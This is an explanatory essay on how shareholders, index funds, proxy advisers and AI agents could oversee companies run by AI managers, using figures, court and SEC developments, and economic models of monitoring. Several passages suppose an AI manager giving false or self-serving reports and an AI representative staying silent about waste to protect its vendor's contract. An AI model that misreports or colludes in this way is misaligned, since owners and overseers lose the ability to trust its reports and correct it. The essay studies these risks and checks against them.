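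When investors refuse to commit new money to funds, the refusal can be slow to take effect. Private equity funds, which raise money from investors such as pension funds to buy whole companies, raised 11 percent less in 2025, the second fall in a row. Yet Kirman and colleagues report that the funds still had a near-record amount to spend, because investors had committed it earlier. The funds also kept companies for about five years on average before selling them, so an investor might wait that long to find out whether an AI-run fund had overpaid.

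A bidder that pays from its own profits does not need anyone's permission. This is Jensen's free cash flow problem again, and it would be most serious for a large AI-run company that had kept its earnings for years. The remaining safeguard would be that company's shareholders, who might already have lost control of it.

Lenders and pension funds could also hand their decisions to AI. If a bank's AI approved a loan to a bidder's AI, and a pension fund's AI chose to invest in the bidder, the deal might go through without any person considering it. Requiring a human signature would help only if the person signing sometimes refused. A pension fund could keep the power to refuse by having its board vote on each new commitment to a bidder. This would take little of the board's time, since the fund makes far fewer such commitments than it casts votes at company meetings.

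### Why AI might make takeovers work better

AI could also strengthen takeovers as a check on managers. Activist investors increasingly use AI to choose their targets, according to Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026). An agent could compare a manufacturer's plants with those of every competitor, estimate what each plant should earn and draft a plan for running them. It could do this for thousands of companies, including small ones that no human analyst follows.

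Cheaper bids would reduce how much managers could waste before attracting one. A bidder with a 10 percent stake gains a tenth of the waste it removes. If the cost of a bid fell from $2 to $0.50 per share outstanding, the waste needed to attract one would fall from $20 to $5 a share. Whether costs would fall this far is conjecture. AI would probably save more on research and legal drafting than on interest, and it would not remove a poison pill.

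AI-run bidders would also find better managers more easily. Goldsmith needed people who could run a tyre company, whereas an AI-run bidder could install a copy of an agent that already ran one well. A bidder's AI might also lack the pride that leads some executives to overpay. If so, more takeovers would happen because the bidder had found a real way to improve the company, and companies with poor AI managers would be taken over sooner.

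Better information could make Grossman and Hart's problem worse, though. Small shareholders have often accepted bids, perhaps partly because they did not know what the bidder planned or what their shares would be worth afterwards. If the retired teacher used an AI assistant to work out that her shares would be worth $100 after the takeover, she would have a good reason to refuse $85. Cheap, accurate analysis would then help bidders find badly run companies but make it harder to profit from buying them, unless the law let a successful bidder buy out the shareholders who refused.

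## Index funds and the weak incentive to oversee companies

Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a published list, now hold many of the votes that could remove a board for neglecting its AI manager. The firms that manage these funds normally cast the votes, although almost none of the money invested is their own.

The largest of these firms are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three. *Do Index Funds Monitor? Revisited* (Gormley and Kim, 2026) puts their combined holding at about 20 percent of the shares of most American public companies. Their share of the votes is higher, partly because many small shareholders don't vote. Around 2020, the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk estimated it at about 25 percent for companies in the S&P 500 and projected that it could reach 40 percent by 2040, according to Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*.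 The scattered shareholders Berle and Means described could not easily act together, but three firms with a quarter of the votes could often decide a close election. Whether they would use those votes well depends on what they gain from doing so.

### What better oversight is worth

Suppose an index fund holds 8 percent of a $10 billion company and charges its savers 0.05 percent a year. If better oversight raises the company's value by 1 percent, the fund's $800 million stake grows by $8 million. The fund's manager collects 0.05 percent of that gain, or $4,000 a year. Even if this extra fee continued forever, it would be worth about $50,000 today at a discount rate of 8 percent. If the manager had to spend $100,000 on an investigation to produce the gain, it would lose money, although the savers would gain 80 times what the investigation cost.

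The firm would also struggle to recover the cost by attracting new customers, because rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much from the improvement without paying for it.

The table compares this fund with other shareholders when the same company's value rises by 1 percent. The stakes and fees are illustrations.

| Shareholder | Stake | Gain on the stake | Gain to whoever casts the votes |
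|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund charging 0.05% a year | 8% | $8 million | $4,000 a year |
| Stock-picking fund charging 0.6% a year | 0.5% | $500,000 | $3,000 a year |
| Hedge fund keeping 20% of profits | 5% | $5 million | $1 million |
| Pension fund running its own portfolio | 0.2% | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The pension fund's stake is one fortieth the size of the index fund's, but the pension fund has fifty times as much to gain as the index fund's manager does in a year. CalSTRS, whose staff run some of its index portfolios, is in roughly this position. However, its staff may not earn more when a company improves, and a holder of 0.2 percent can rarely decide a vote.

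### Whether index funds do too little

In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) argue that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship, meaning a fund's oversight of companies through voting, talks and monitoring. They also expect these managers to defer too much to the companies' executives.

An index fund manager can have business reasons to defer to a company's executives. Companies choose who manages their employees' retirement savings, and a fund manager that opposes the executives may lose that work. If voting against them brought a 1 percent chance of losing an account worth $1 million a year in fees, the expected loss would be $10,000 a year, more than the $4,000 that better oversight would bring in. A fund manager that often voted against boards might also lead politicians and regulators to limit its power.

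The size of the stewardship teams fits this account. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* that the Big Three averaged 21 stewardship staff in 2017, for 17,849 companies. If one team of that size covered all of them, each person would have about 850 companies and a little over two working hours a year for each. With three times the staff, each company would get about seven hours a year.

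The legal scholars Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon replied that index funds compete for savers' money with funds that pick stocks. An index fund cannot sell a badly governed company as a stock picker can, so its manager has to improve the companies it holds or risk losing customers. The manager can also spread the cost of a general policy over thousands of companies. If one voting policy raised the value of 1,000 companies like the one above by 1 percent each, it would add $4 million a year to the manager's fees. The competition argument is weaker than the scale argument, because stock pickers own many of the same companies and would gain from the improvements too.

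Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, also legal scholars, compared index funds with the shareholders who would decide the outcome of votes if index funds abstained. Most of these shareholders, like the stock-picking fund in the table, have even less to gain. A large holder also has more reason to vote carefully, because its vote is more likely to settle the outcome.

These replies are a good defence of letting index funds vote, but an index fund could oversee companies better than most other shareholders and still do far less than its savers would want. The replies also apply better to general policies, such as asking for more independent directors, than to questions about one company. A firm that manages index funds would earn very little by finding out whether a particular manufacturer was building too many plants.

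### Evidence from companies that changed lists

Companies with many index fund shareholders differ from other companies in many ways, so a simple comparison would not show what the funds had caused. Researchers have therefore compared companies near the boundary between two stock indexes. The Russell 1000 covers roughly the thousand largest American companies, and the Russell 2000 covers the next two thousand. Companies near the boundary are similar in size, but index funds buy more of the shares of those just inside the Russell 2000, because they are among the largest in that index instead of among the smallest in the Russell 1000.

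Appel, Gormley and Keim (2016), in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners*, used this difference and found that index fund ownership led to more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights. They thought the funds achieved this through their large voting blocks.

Heath and colleagues used the same boundary but followed companies that switched lists for the three years before and after the switch. In the version they published in 2022, more index fund ownership led to less independent boards, executive pay that depended less on performance, and lower profitability and market value. They also found that index funds were less likely than actively managed funds to vote against company managers on contentious questions.

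Gormley and Kim trace most of the disagreement to a mistake in the comparison group. A company that drops from the Russell 1000 to the Russell 2000 has been shrinking relative to others, so it should be compared only with companies that had also been shrinking but narrowly stayed in the Russell 1000. Heath and colleagues also compared it with companies that had nearly grown out of the Russell 2000. Next to those growing companies, it would have looked worse even if index funds had no effect on it.

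Gormley and Kim corrected the comparison using Heath and colleagues' data. Index funds still held about 1.2 percentage points more of a company's shares after it moved to the Russell 2000, but the estimated harm to pay, profitability and market value disappeared. The corrected results also gave little sign that index funds had replaced stock pickers. Index funds had mostly replaced institutions that held smaller stakes and had a smaller share of their portfolios in the company.

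The correction does not fully support the 2016 paper either. Gormley and Kim found no gain in board independence when they followed companies that switched, possibly because boards change slowly. Gormley also co-wrote the 2016 paper, so he has an interest in the dispute, but other researchers can check the correction against the published data.

A shift of 1.2 percentage points is small, and the owners whom index funds replaced probably had little reason to watch companies closely. The corrected results therefore suggest that index funds are no worse than other weak overseers. They do not show what happens when index funds replace stock pickers, or how much companies would improve if somebody spent the $100,000. The correction does not affect the finding that index funds oppose managers less often than active funds do, because that finding does not depend on the Russell comparison.

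### Activists who propose and index funds that decide

In 2013 the legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon described a division of labour that could make up for the weak incentive. Big institutions rarely start a campaign to change a company, but they will consider somebody else's. An activist hedge fund finds a company that is doing badly and proposes a plan to the other shareholders. The index funds then only have to choose between the activist's case and the board's, which costs much less than investigating the company. Because the activist's own stake is too small to win a vote, a plan that would benefit only the activist should fail.

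The hedge fund in the table could spend several hundred thousand dollars on research and still make a profit. But activists campaign only when they expect the gain to cover the cost and to come soon enough for their own investors. They would probably ignore a company that wasted a little money every year.

The best-known recent case is ExxonMobil's 2021 board election. Engine No. 1, an investment fund with a tiny stake, argued that the oil company needed a credible plan for the shift to other forms of energy. It won three board seats, and the Big Three backed some of its nominees, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers*. The Big Three's votes can therefore matter a great deal to a small activist, but the political reaction to the election has made such votes riskier for them.

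### New rules for large passive holders

An investor who owns more than 5 percent of an American company has to report the stake. Investors who don't intend to influence control can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file Schedule 13D, which requires much more disclosure. The Big Three are among the largest shareholders of most S&P 500 companies, so they rely heavily on the short form.

In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, took a stricter view of whether investors who pressed companies on environmental and social issues could use the short form. BlackRock and Vanguard temporarily held fewer meetings with companies, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine talks would not count against their eligibility for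 the short form.

The next month, the SEC published the results of its investigation into the Exxon election. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) notes that the SEC found no violations but expressed "serious concerns" about Climate Action 100+, an investor coalition that had supported the campaign. The SEC warned that belonging to a group whose stated purpose is to change or influence control of a company could count against an investor who wants to use the short form. Its report also describes pension funds in the coalition pushing the asset managers to take tougher positions. This fits the table, since pension funds have more to gain from better companies but need the asset managers' votes. The report gives asset managers more reason to resist such pressure.

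BlackRock and Vanguard have also divided their stewardship work between separate teams. This reduces the number of votes each team controls, but it could weaken the incentive further. If a firm split an 8 percent stake evenly between two teams, each team's share of the extra fee would be $2,000, while a proper investigation would cost as much as before.

In December 2026 the SEC went further and told investment advisers that they need not vote at all. Its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* allows the manager of an index fund to agree with the fund to cast no votes, to abstain on everything, or to vote only on certain matters such as mergers, provided the fund gives informed consent. About 3 percent of company meetings would have too few votes to be valid if index funds took no part, according to research the SEC cites.

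Another option is mirror voting, in which the manager casts the fund's votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders' votes. This increases the power of large insiders. Suppose index funds hold 25 percent of a company's votes, its founder holds 20 percent, and everyone votes. If the index funds decide for themselves, opponents of the founder need more than 50 of the 80 percent that the founder does not hold, or about 63 percent of it. If the index funds mirror the other shareholders, the other 75 percent determines the outcome. Opponents then need more than 37.5 of the remaining 55 percent, or about 68 percent of it.

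### Passing votes to savers

Pass-through voting lets a fund's savers influence its votes, usually by choosing from a short list of voting policies. More than 900 funds offered this in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*).

Take-up is growing fast from a low level. Vanguard (2026) reports that 507,000 investors used its programme in 2026, up from 82,000 in 2025. Their holdings totalled $151 billion, a little under 4 percent of the roughly $4 trillion eligible. Vanguard plans to extend the programme to all its American share index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for another $120 billion in funds due to join.

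| Policy chosen in 2026 | Share of participating assets |
|---|---|
| Vote as the company's board recommends | 38% |
| Vote as the fund itself would | 28% |
| Follow an outside adviser's policy focused on wealth | 22% |
| Follow an outside adviser's environmental and social policy | 12% |
| Mirror other shareholders | 1% |

The most popular policy casts a saver's votes as the company's directors recommend, even though those votes are supposed to hold the directors to account. A saver may have good reasons to choose it, such as distrust of asset managers' political views. But if the directors have come to depend on an AI manager's advice, the AI manager could indirectly decide how those votes are cast, including votes on whether the directors keep their jobs.

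Pass-through voting helps when savers disagree about what companies should do, but it doesn't give anybody a reason to investigate a company. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that keeps 0.02 percent of its money in the $10 billion company has a $20 stake in it. A 1 percent improvement is worth 20 cents to her, which is too little to justify spending an evening reading the company's accounts. A saver who picks a voting policy once also relies on the policy's author to notice when a company's conduct changes.

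### When AI runs the companies

If an AI manager ran the manufacturer, a stewardship team would have far more decisions to oversee, but the fees gained by improving the company would stay the same. Suppose the manufacturer is worth $10 billion, and its AI manager spends $100 million on a plant worth only $62.5 million to shareholders. The index fund's 8 percent share of the $37.5 million loss is $3 million, and the firm that manages the fund loses $1,500 a year in fees. The firm could not afford much of an expert's time to prevent such a loss, even if the AI manager built another such plant every year.

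An AI manager's speed makes the problem worse when decisions are hard to reverse. Shareholders usually elect directors once a year, and the AI manager may have signed contracts for several plants before the next election. A stewardship team with two hours for the company would have to rely on the board's account of those contracts, and the AI manager might have written that account.

Activists could still investigate individual companies, and index funds could choose which side to support. That choice would be harder if the AI manager could answer every criticism at length and the activist could not see its records. Some investors already use AI tools in place of proxy advisers, and these tools could make the documents cheaper to read. If they cut the cost of a good investigation from $100,000 to $1,000, the investigation would pay for itself even if it earned the index fund firm only $4,000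 a year. The firm might still not act on the results if it expected to lose a client or its right to use the short form.

Index funds are better placed to deal with faults that many companies share. Suppose the same AI model runs 500 companies like the manufacturer, and a flaw in the model's training costs each company 1 percent of its value. Fixing the flaw everywhere would add $2 million a year to the index fund manager's fees. The manager might also notice the flaw sooner than other shareholders, because it could compare companies that use one vendor's agents with those that use another's.

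A general voting policy would also cost an index fund little per company. For example, the fund could vote against directors who had never tested whether their company could run for a week without its AI manager. The fund could apply this policy without judging the AI manager's decisions, and the policy would protect the owners' power to dismiss the AI manager. But if several large funds campaigned together for the policy, they might have to show the SEC that they were not trying to influence control of the companies.

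Savers could also pay for more oversight. If the index fund raised its fee from 0.05 to 0.06 percent and spent the difference on stewardship, it would have another $80,000 a year for this one company. The savers would come out ahead if this raised the company's value by more than 0.01 percent a year. But each saver could do slightly better by moving to a rival fund that held the same shares and charged 0.05 percent, so the extra fee would probably last only if most index funds charged it. In its latest guidance, the SEC instead invites funds to consider whether voting less would let them charge less.

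## AI agents as shareholders' representatives

Index funds do little to oversee individual companies because investigating a company costs far more than the fund's manager can earn from it. If AI agents made investigation almost free, every shareholder could have her own agent. It would read the company's records, question the company's AI manager, vote her shares and warn her when something looked wrong.

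Suppose CalSTRS had such a representative at the manufacturer whose AI manager keeps building plants. The representative could ask what return the manager expected from each new plant, check what the last five had earned, and tell the fund's staff that three had earned less than the cost of capital. It could then vote against the directors who approved those three. A retired teacher with 50 shares of her own could have a representative that does the same.

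CalSTRS votes at about 10,000 company meetings a year. A person who spent two hours preparing for each would need 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. If an AI agent could do the same reading for $5 a meeting, the total would be $50,000, and the fund could afford to have the agent read much more. The teacher's 50 shares would still almost never decide a vote, but she could vote carefully without giving up anything. If millions of small shareholders did the same, their combined votes could decide the outcome.

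### Proxy advisers

Most big investors already pay proxy advisers to do much of this reading. These firms study the questions put to shareholders, recommend how to vote, and often handle the voting too. The largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees investment managers, blames regulators for some of the advisers' influence. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech to New York lawyers, he said that fund managers came to believe they had to vote on everything, and that buying recommendations was the cheapest and safest way to do it. Many made the adviser's recommendation their default, which they can override, though it takes effort.

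A proxy adviser is one more agent between the owner and the company. It owns no shares, so it loses nothing directly when its advice is bad. It may also give the same recommendation to hundreds of funds whose savers want different things.

In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, stopped using proxy advisers for American companies. It replaced them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI system that manages the votes, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). The bank had already said it would stop taking the advisers' recommendations and rely on its own stewardship team (Romanek, *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*), so the AI system took over work that the bank had partly brought in-house.

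Torrenzano (2026) argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* that JPMorgan may be making itself the new gatekeeper. The bank has a conflict of interest that ISS lacks, since it also lends to and advises many of the companies whose shares it votes. But it earns fees on the value of those shares, so it has at least a small stake in voting well. It will take several years of company results to judge whether Proxy IQ's recommendations are better.

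Proxy advisers are changing too. From 2027 Glass Lewis will replace its single recommendation with a choice of perspectives oriented towards management, governance, activism or sustainability (The Irish Times, *Glass Lewis to end benchmark voting recommendations on proxy issues*, 2025). It plans to use AI to fit its advice to each client, and in September 2026 it merged with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company (Dina, *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre*, 2026). ISS is keeping its standard policy but also sells research without recommendations (Governance Intelligence, *Glass Lewis to ditch ‘benchmark’ or ‘house’ policies from 2027*, 2025). These changes should make votes reflect clients' views more closely, but they do not by themselves give anyone better information about what a company is doing.

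### Norway's sovereign fund

The most detailed published results come from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign fund. In 2025 it began using language models to screen every company on the day it enters the fund's share portfolio. Within 24 hours, the models flag possible links to problems such as fraud, corruption or forced labour. They search more widely than commercial data services, which helps most with small companies in emerging markets, where only a local newspaper may have reported a scandal. Staff review the findings before deciding anything. The fund reports that in several cases it sold shares before the wider market reacted.

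Those cases are encouraging, but the fund does not compare them with flagged companies whose shares later did well. All its sales of risky companies, most of which predate these tools, have together added 0.68 percentage points to its return on shares since 2012. In 2025 they lowered that return by 0.04 points. One year is too short to judge the tools, and the figure includes sales made without the AI.

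The Norwegian system also does only part of a representative's job. It mostly reads public information, and it speeds up the sale of shares rather than efforts to change how companies behave. The fund says it does not dictate companies' operational decisions. In 2025 it voted on 108,325 proposals and supported the board on 94 percent of them.

The fund has also used AI to check its own stewardship. It had a model analyse notes from 32,000 company meetings over a decade, then examined 59 companies it had pressed to adopt climate targets. It found that 17 percent had adopted them, a higher rate than among similar companies it had not pressed. That is only about ten companies, and the fund may have chosen ones that were already willing. But few investors check whether their meetings achieve anything, and using AI to read the notes makes this much easier.

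### AI delegates for token holders

Some online organisations issue tokens that carry votes, typically on how to spend a shared pool of money. Few token holders vote, so many of these organisations let holders assign their votes to a delegate. The NEAR Foundation, which supports a blockchain network, said in 2025 that it was developing AI delegates that would learn members' preferences and vote on their behalf.

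*DAO-AI* (Capponi et al., 2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals. The AI read each proposal and the earlier discussion, then chose a side, and its choices closely matched the actual results. This is weak evidence of good judgment, because where most proposals pass easily, a voter that approved everything would also match most results. Nor does it show that the AI would dissent when the majority is wrong, which is when a representative is most valuable.

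Token organisations are also an unusually easy place to start using AI representatives. Their payments are recorded on a public ledger that no manager can secretly rewrite, and software can carry out some decisions automatically after a vote. An agent representing a manufacturer's shareholders would have neither advantage.

### Learning what the owner wants

An AI agent that misunderstands the shareholder it represents will vote badly, however well it reads the proposals. Almazora reports that 85 percent of 914 investors surveyed for Vanguard thought it important that fund managers consider their preferences. Yet most savers offered pass-through voting have not chosen a voting policy. An agent would therefore often have to guess what the shareholder wants or use a default policy, and whoever wrote the default would control many votes.

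A default for uncast votes can have a large effect. In 2025 about a third of the votes cast at the bank Goldman Sachs opposed $80 million of bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote, according to Hunter (2026), in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*. Opposition would have been about 25 percent if a default had cast all the missing votes with the board, and about 50 percent if it had cast them against. ExxonMobil already has a programme that lets small shareholders have their shares automatically follow the board's recommendations, which raises turnout but adds no oversight.

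A better method would be to show the owner a dozen real decisions, with the likely cost of each option, and ask what she would have done. The representative could then tell her how it would have voted last year and let her correct it. She should repeat this periodically, since her wishes may change. She should also check that the votes change with her wishes, because Park's experiments suggest that a model may keep some of its vendor's priorities regardless of its instructions.

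A file of what owners want and how they vote would be sensitive. The SEC has demanded millions of lines of data on how ISS's clients voted, and ISS went to court in September 2026 to resist, according to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026). Owners might be less frank with a representative if they thought a regulator or the company could read their answers.

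### Obtaining truthful records

Even a representative that knows exactly what its owner wants can be misled if it reads only what the AI manager has written. Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring relies on the supervisor being able to check work easily and the agent having no reason to distort what it reveals. Delegation tends to undermine both conditions.

An AI agent representing shareholders can guard against false reports from an AI manager by checking them against records that somebody else produced. If the manager reports that a new plant is running at 90 percent of capacity, the representative could compare this with the plant's electricity bills, suppliers' invoices and deliveries to customers. It could also pay a person to visit the plant. The manager would find it much harder to make all these sources match a false report than to write a convincing one.

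But most shareholders have no right to see such records, although the sole member of a company under Delaware's draft bill would have one. Hiring an agent does not give shareholders that right. In the scheme that Zhang and Xu propose for online accounts, an agent may do only what the account holder is already entitled to do, and a shareholder's agent would presumably be limited in the same way.

Companies also have a good reason to refuse wider access. A competitor could buy a share and send a representative to read the manufacturer's costs. One solution would be for an independent auditor to keep a copy of the records. Representatives could examine them on the auditor's computers and take away only their conclusions, such as whether a plant earned more than its cost of capital.

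### Judging and acting

An AI manager makes so many decisions that even an accurate representative could raise too many false alarms. Suppose the manager makes 50,000 decisions a year, ten of which are seriously bad. The representative catches nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the good decisions. The owner gets about 509 warnings, only nine of them real, and will probably stop reading them. If the representative looked only at the 200 largest decisions, four of them bad, the same error rates would give her about four real warnings and two false ones. She would miss some problems in the smaller decisions but could investigate every warning.

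Owners could measure these error rates by testing the representative on old cases with known right answers, or by having the auditor plant mistakes in a copy of the records. Daly similarly wants people to review the output of AI voting tools and be able to audit it.

A representative's correct warning is useful only if someone can act on it. The representative can vote, but the next election may be months away, and a small holder's vote will not decide it. To change the company, representatives of many owners would have to agree on new directors. Large investors that coordinated in this way could face the SEC's stricter disclosure rules.

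Competition law might be another obstacle. In a 1987 letter, the US Justice Department said it did not intend to challenge ISS, on the understanding that ISS would not advise on companies' operations. It withdrew the letter in August 2026, citing concentration among proxy advisers, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026). The withdrawal does not mean that ISS broke the law. But an owner worried about needless plants would want advice about operations. If one vendor represented the owners of every manufacturer in an industry, its advice could limit how much all of them built and so harm their customers.

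The representative may also act wrongly, such as by selling a large stake because of a false report. Owners could let it vote within a written policy but require a person to approve any sale or lawsuit. Some pension funds already have written voting policies that cover AI. Majority Action (2026) reports that San Francisco's and Vermont's funds are adding language to theirs about holding boards accountable for AI.

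### Who monitors the monitor

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz considered how to keep the person who watches a team from slacking. When two men lift heavy cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked. Each is therefore tempted to slack, so the team gains by having somebody watch. But the watcher can slack too. Alchian and Demsetz proposed giving the watcher whatever income is left after paying the rest of the team, along with the right to change its members. The watcher then earns less by watching badly.

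Shareholders in a large company are supposed to monitor its managers because they receive the income left after everyone else is paid, but most own too little for this to be worth their time. AI representatives could monitor the managers for them. However, that income would not motivate an AI, so each shareholder would have to monitor her representative herself.

Checking a representative's votes is much easier than watching the company. If a representative casts 100,000 votes and gets 10 percent of them wrong, an owner who checks 30 at random has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. If it gets only one vote in a thousand wrong, her chance falls to 3 percent, so she should also check the votes with the most money at stake. She also has to be able to recognise a mistake, which may take an expert.

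Choosing a representative could be harder than checking one. Rauba and colleagues describe the used-car market, where buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, and sellers of good cars drop out. The same could happen with representatives if owners cannot tell good ones from bad. Published results from an independent tester would help, as would a warranty that made the vendor pay for failures.

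### Collusion between supervisor and agent

A representative might see a problem and keep quiet. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled this with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent's output depends on its effort and on conditions that it always knows but the other two may not. When conditions are good, the agent can produce the usual amount with little effort, which gives it an agency rent. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, and can hide this proof but not forge it.

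Suppose the agent's rent is $1 million and the supervisor finds proof that conditions are good. The agent would pay up to $1 million for silence, so the principal must offer the supervisor at least that much for reporting. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by using only contracts that make such bribes pointless. But these contracts are expensive, because a risk-averse supervisor wants extra pay when its income depends on what it finds. The principal therefore also reduces the agent's rent by asking for less output when the agent reports bad conditions and the supervisor has found nothing.

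Nobody can bribe an AI representative that has no use for money, but its vendor still has a financial interest in what it reports. Suppose one vendor earns $3 million a year for running the manufacturer and $50,000 for representing its shareholders. If the AI representative reported that the AI manager was wasting money, the vendor could lose the larger contract. Paying the vendor enough to offset that risk would cost the shareholders far too much. They would do better to hire a representative from a vendor that does no other business with the manufacturer.

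Milder ties to an AI supplier can also matter. In 2026 Anthropic's website quoted the Norwegian fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, describing Claude as indispensable and crediting it with saving 213,000 working hours. *Oljefondsjefen stilte opp for AI-reklame* (Nordseth, 2026) reports that the fund later admitted it should have refused to take part, and that several experts warned of conflicts of interest. Nothing suggests that this affected any investment, but an investor that has publicly praised its AI supplier may be slower to announce that the supplier's product missed a fraud.

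If several owners had representatives from different vendors, anyone who wanted to hide a problem would have to silence all of them. This protects the owners only if each representative would have found the problem.

### What a second representative adds

Suppose that two representatives each miss 10 percent of problems. If the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both miss a given problem is

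0.1² + *r* × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09*r*.

| Correlation of errors (*r*) | Problems both miss | Share of the first one's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second representative catches only half as many of the problems the first one misses as an independent representative would. A less accurate representative can therefore be the better choice if its errors are independent of the first's. If the first missed 10 percent of problems and the second independently missed 20 percent, only 2 percent would go undetected.

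Different AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same design had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

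The 60 percent measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. Because *r* depends on how often they are wrong together, the 60 percent can't show which row of the table applies. An owner would have to estimate *r* by testing both representatives on the same planted mistakes. The 60 percent also comes from test questions, which differ from company records, and from models that are now old. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved, so newer models may not have solved the problem.

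Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A representative might therefore approve an AI manager's bad plan because it would have made the same one. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work supports this concern. However, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) found that, on questions with checkable answers, strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were right. Harmful preference appeared when the judge had itself answered the question wrongly, and longer reasoning before judging reduced it.

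If a million owners used representatives built on the same model, the model's developer would have more influence over their votes than the proxy adviser ISS ever had. SEC chair Paul Atkins has urged fund managers to rely less on any single source of voting advice, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). His advice applies at least as well to AI models as to proxy advisers.

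### When representatives would restore control

AI representatives would help most where an owner has power over a company but cannot follow its business, as might happen to the sole owner of an AI-run company. She would need a representative she could replace that took instructions only from her, came from a different vendor than the AI manager, and could check the manager's reports against outside records.

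CalSTRS would gain less at the manufacturer. Its representative could tell it that the new plants were a waste, but the fund would still need other shareholders to agree, directors willing to act, and another manager to put in charge. If many shareholders had good representatives, getting them to agree would be much easier, because they could all learn about the waste at the same time. Finding willing directors and another manager would depend on what the company had done to stay able to run without its AI manager.

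A representative would merely add another agent if it read only the manager's reports, shared the manager's blind spots, or voted by a default that the shareholder had never considered. It could even leave her worse off, because its reassuring monthly messages may keep her from selling her shares or demanding a dividend, as she might if she knew that nobody was watching the company.
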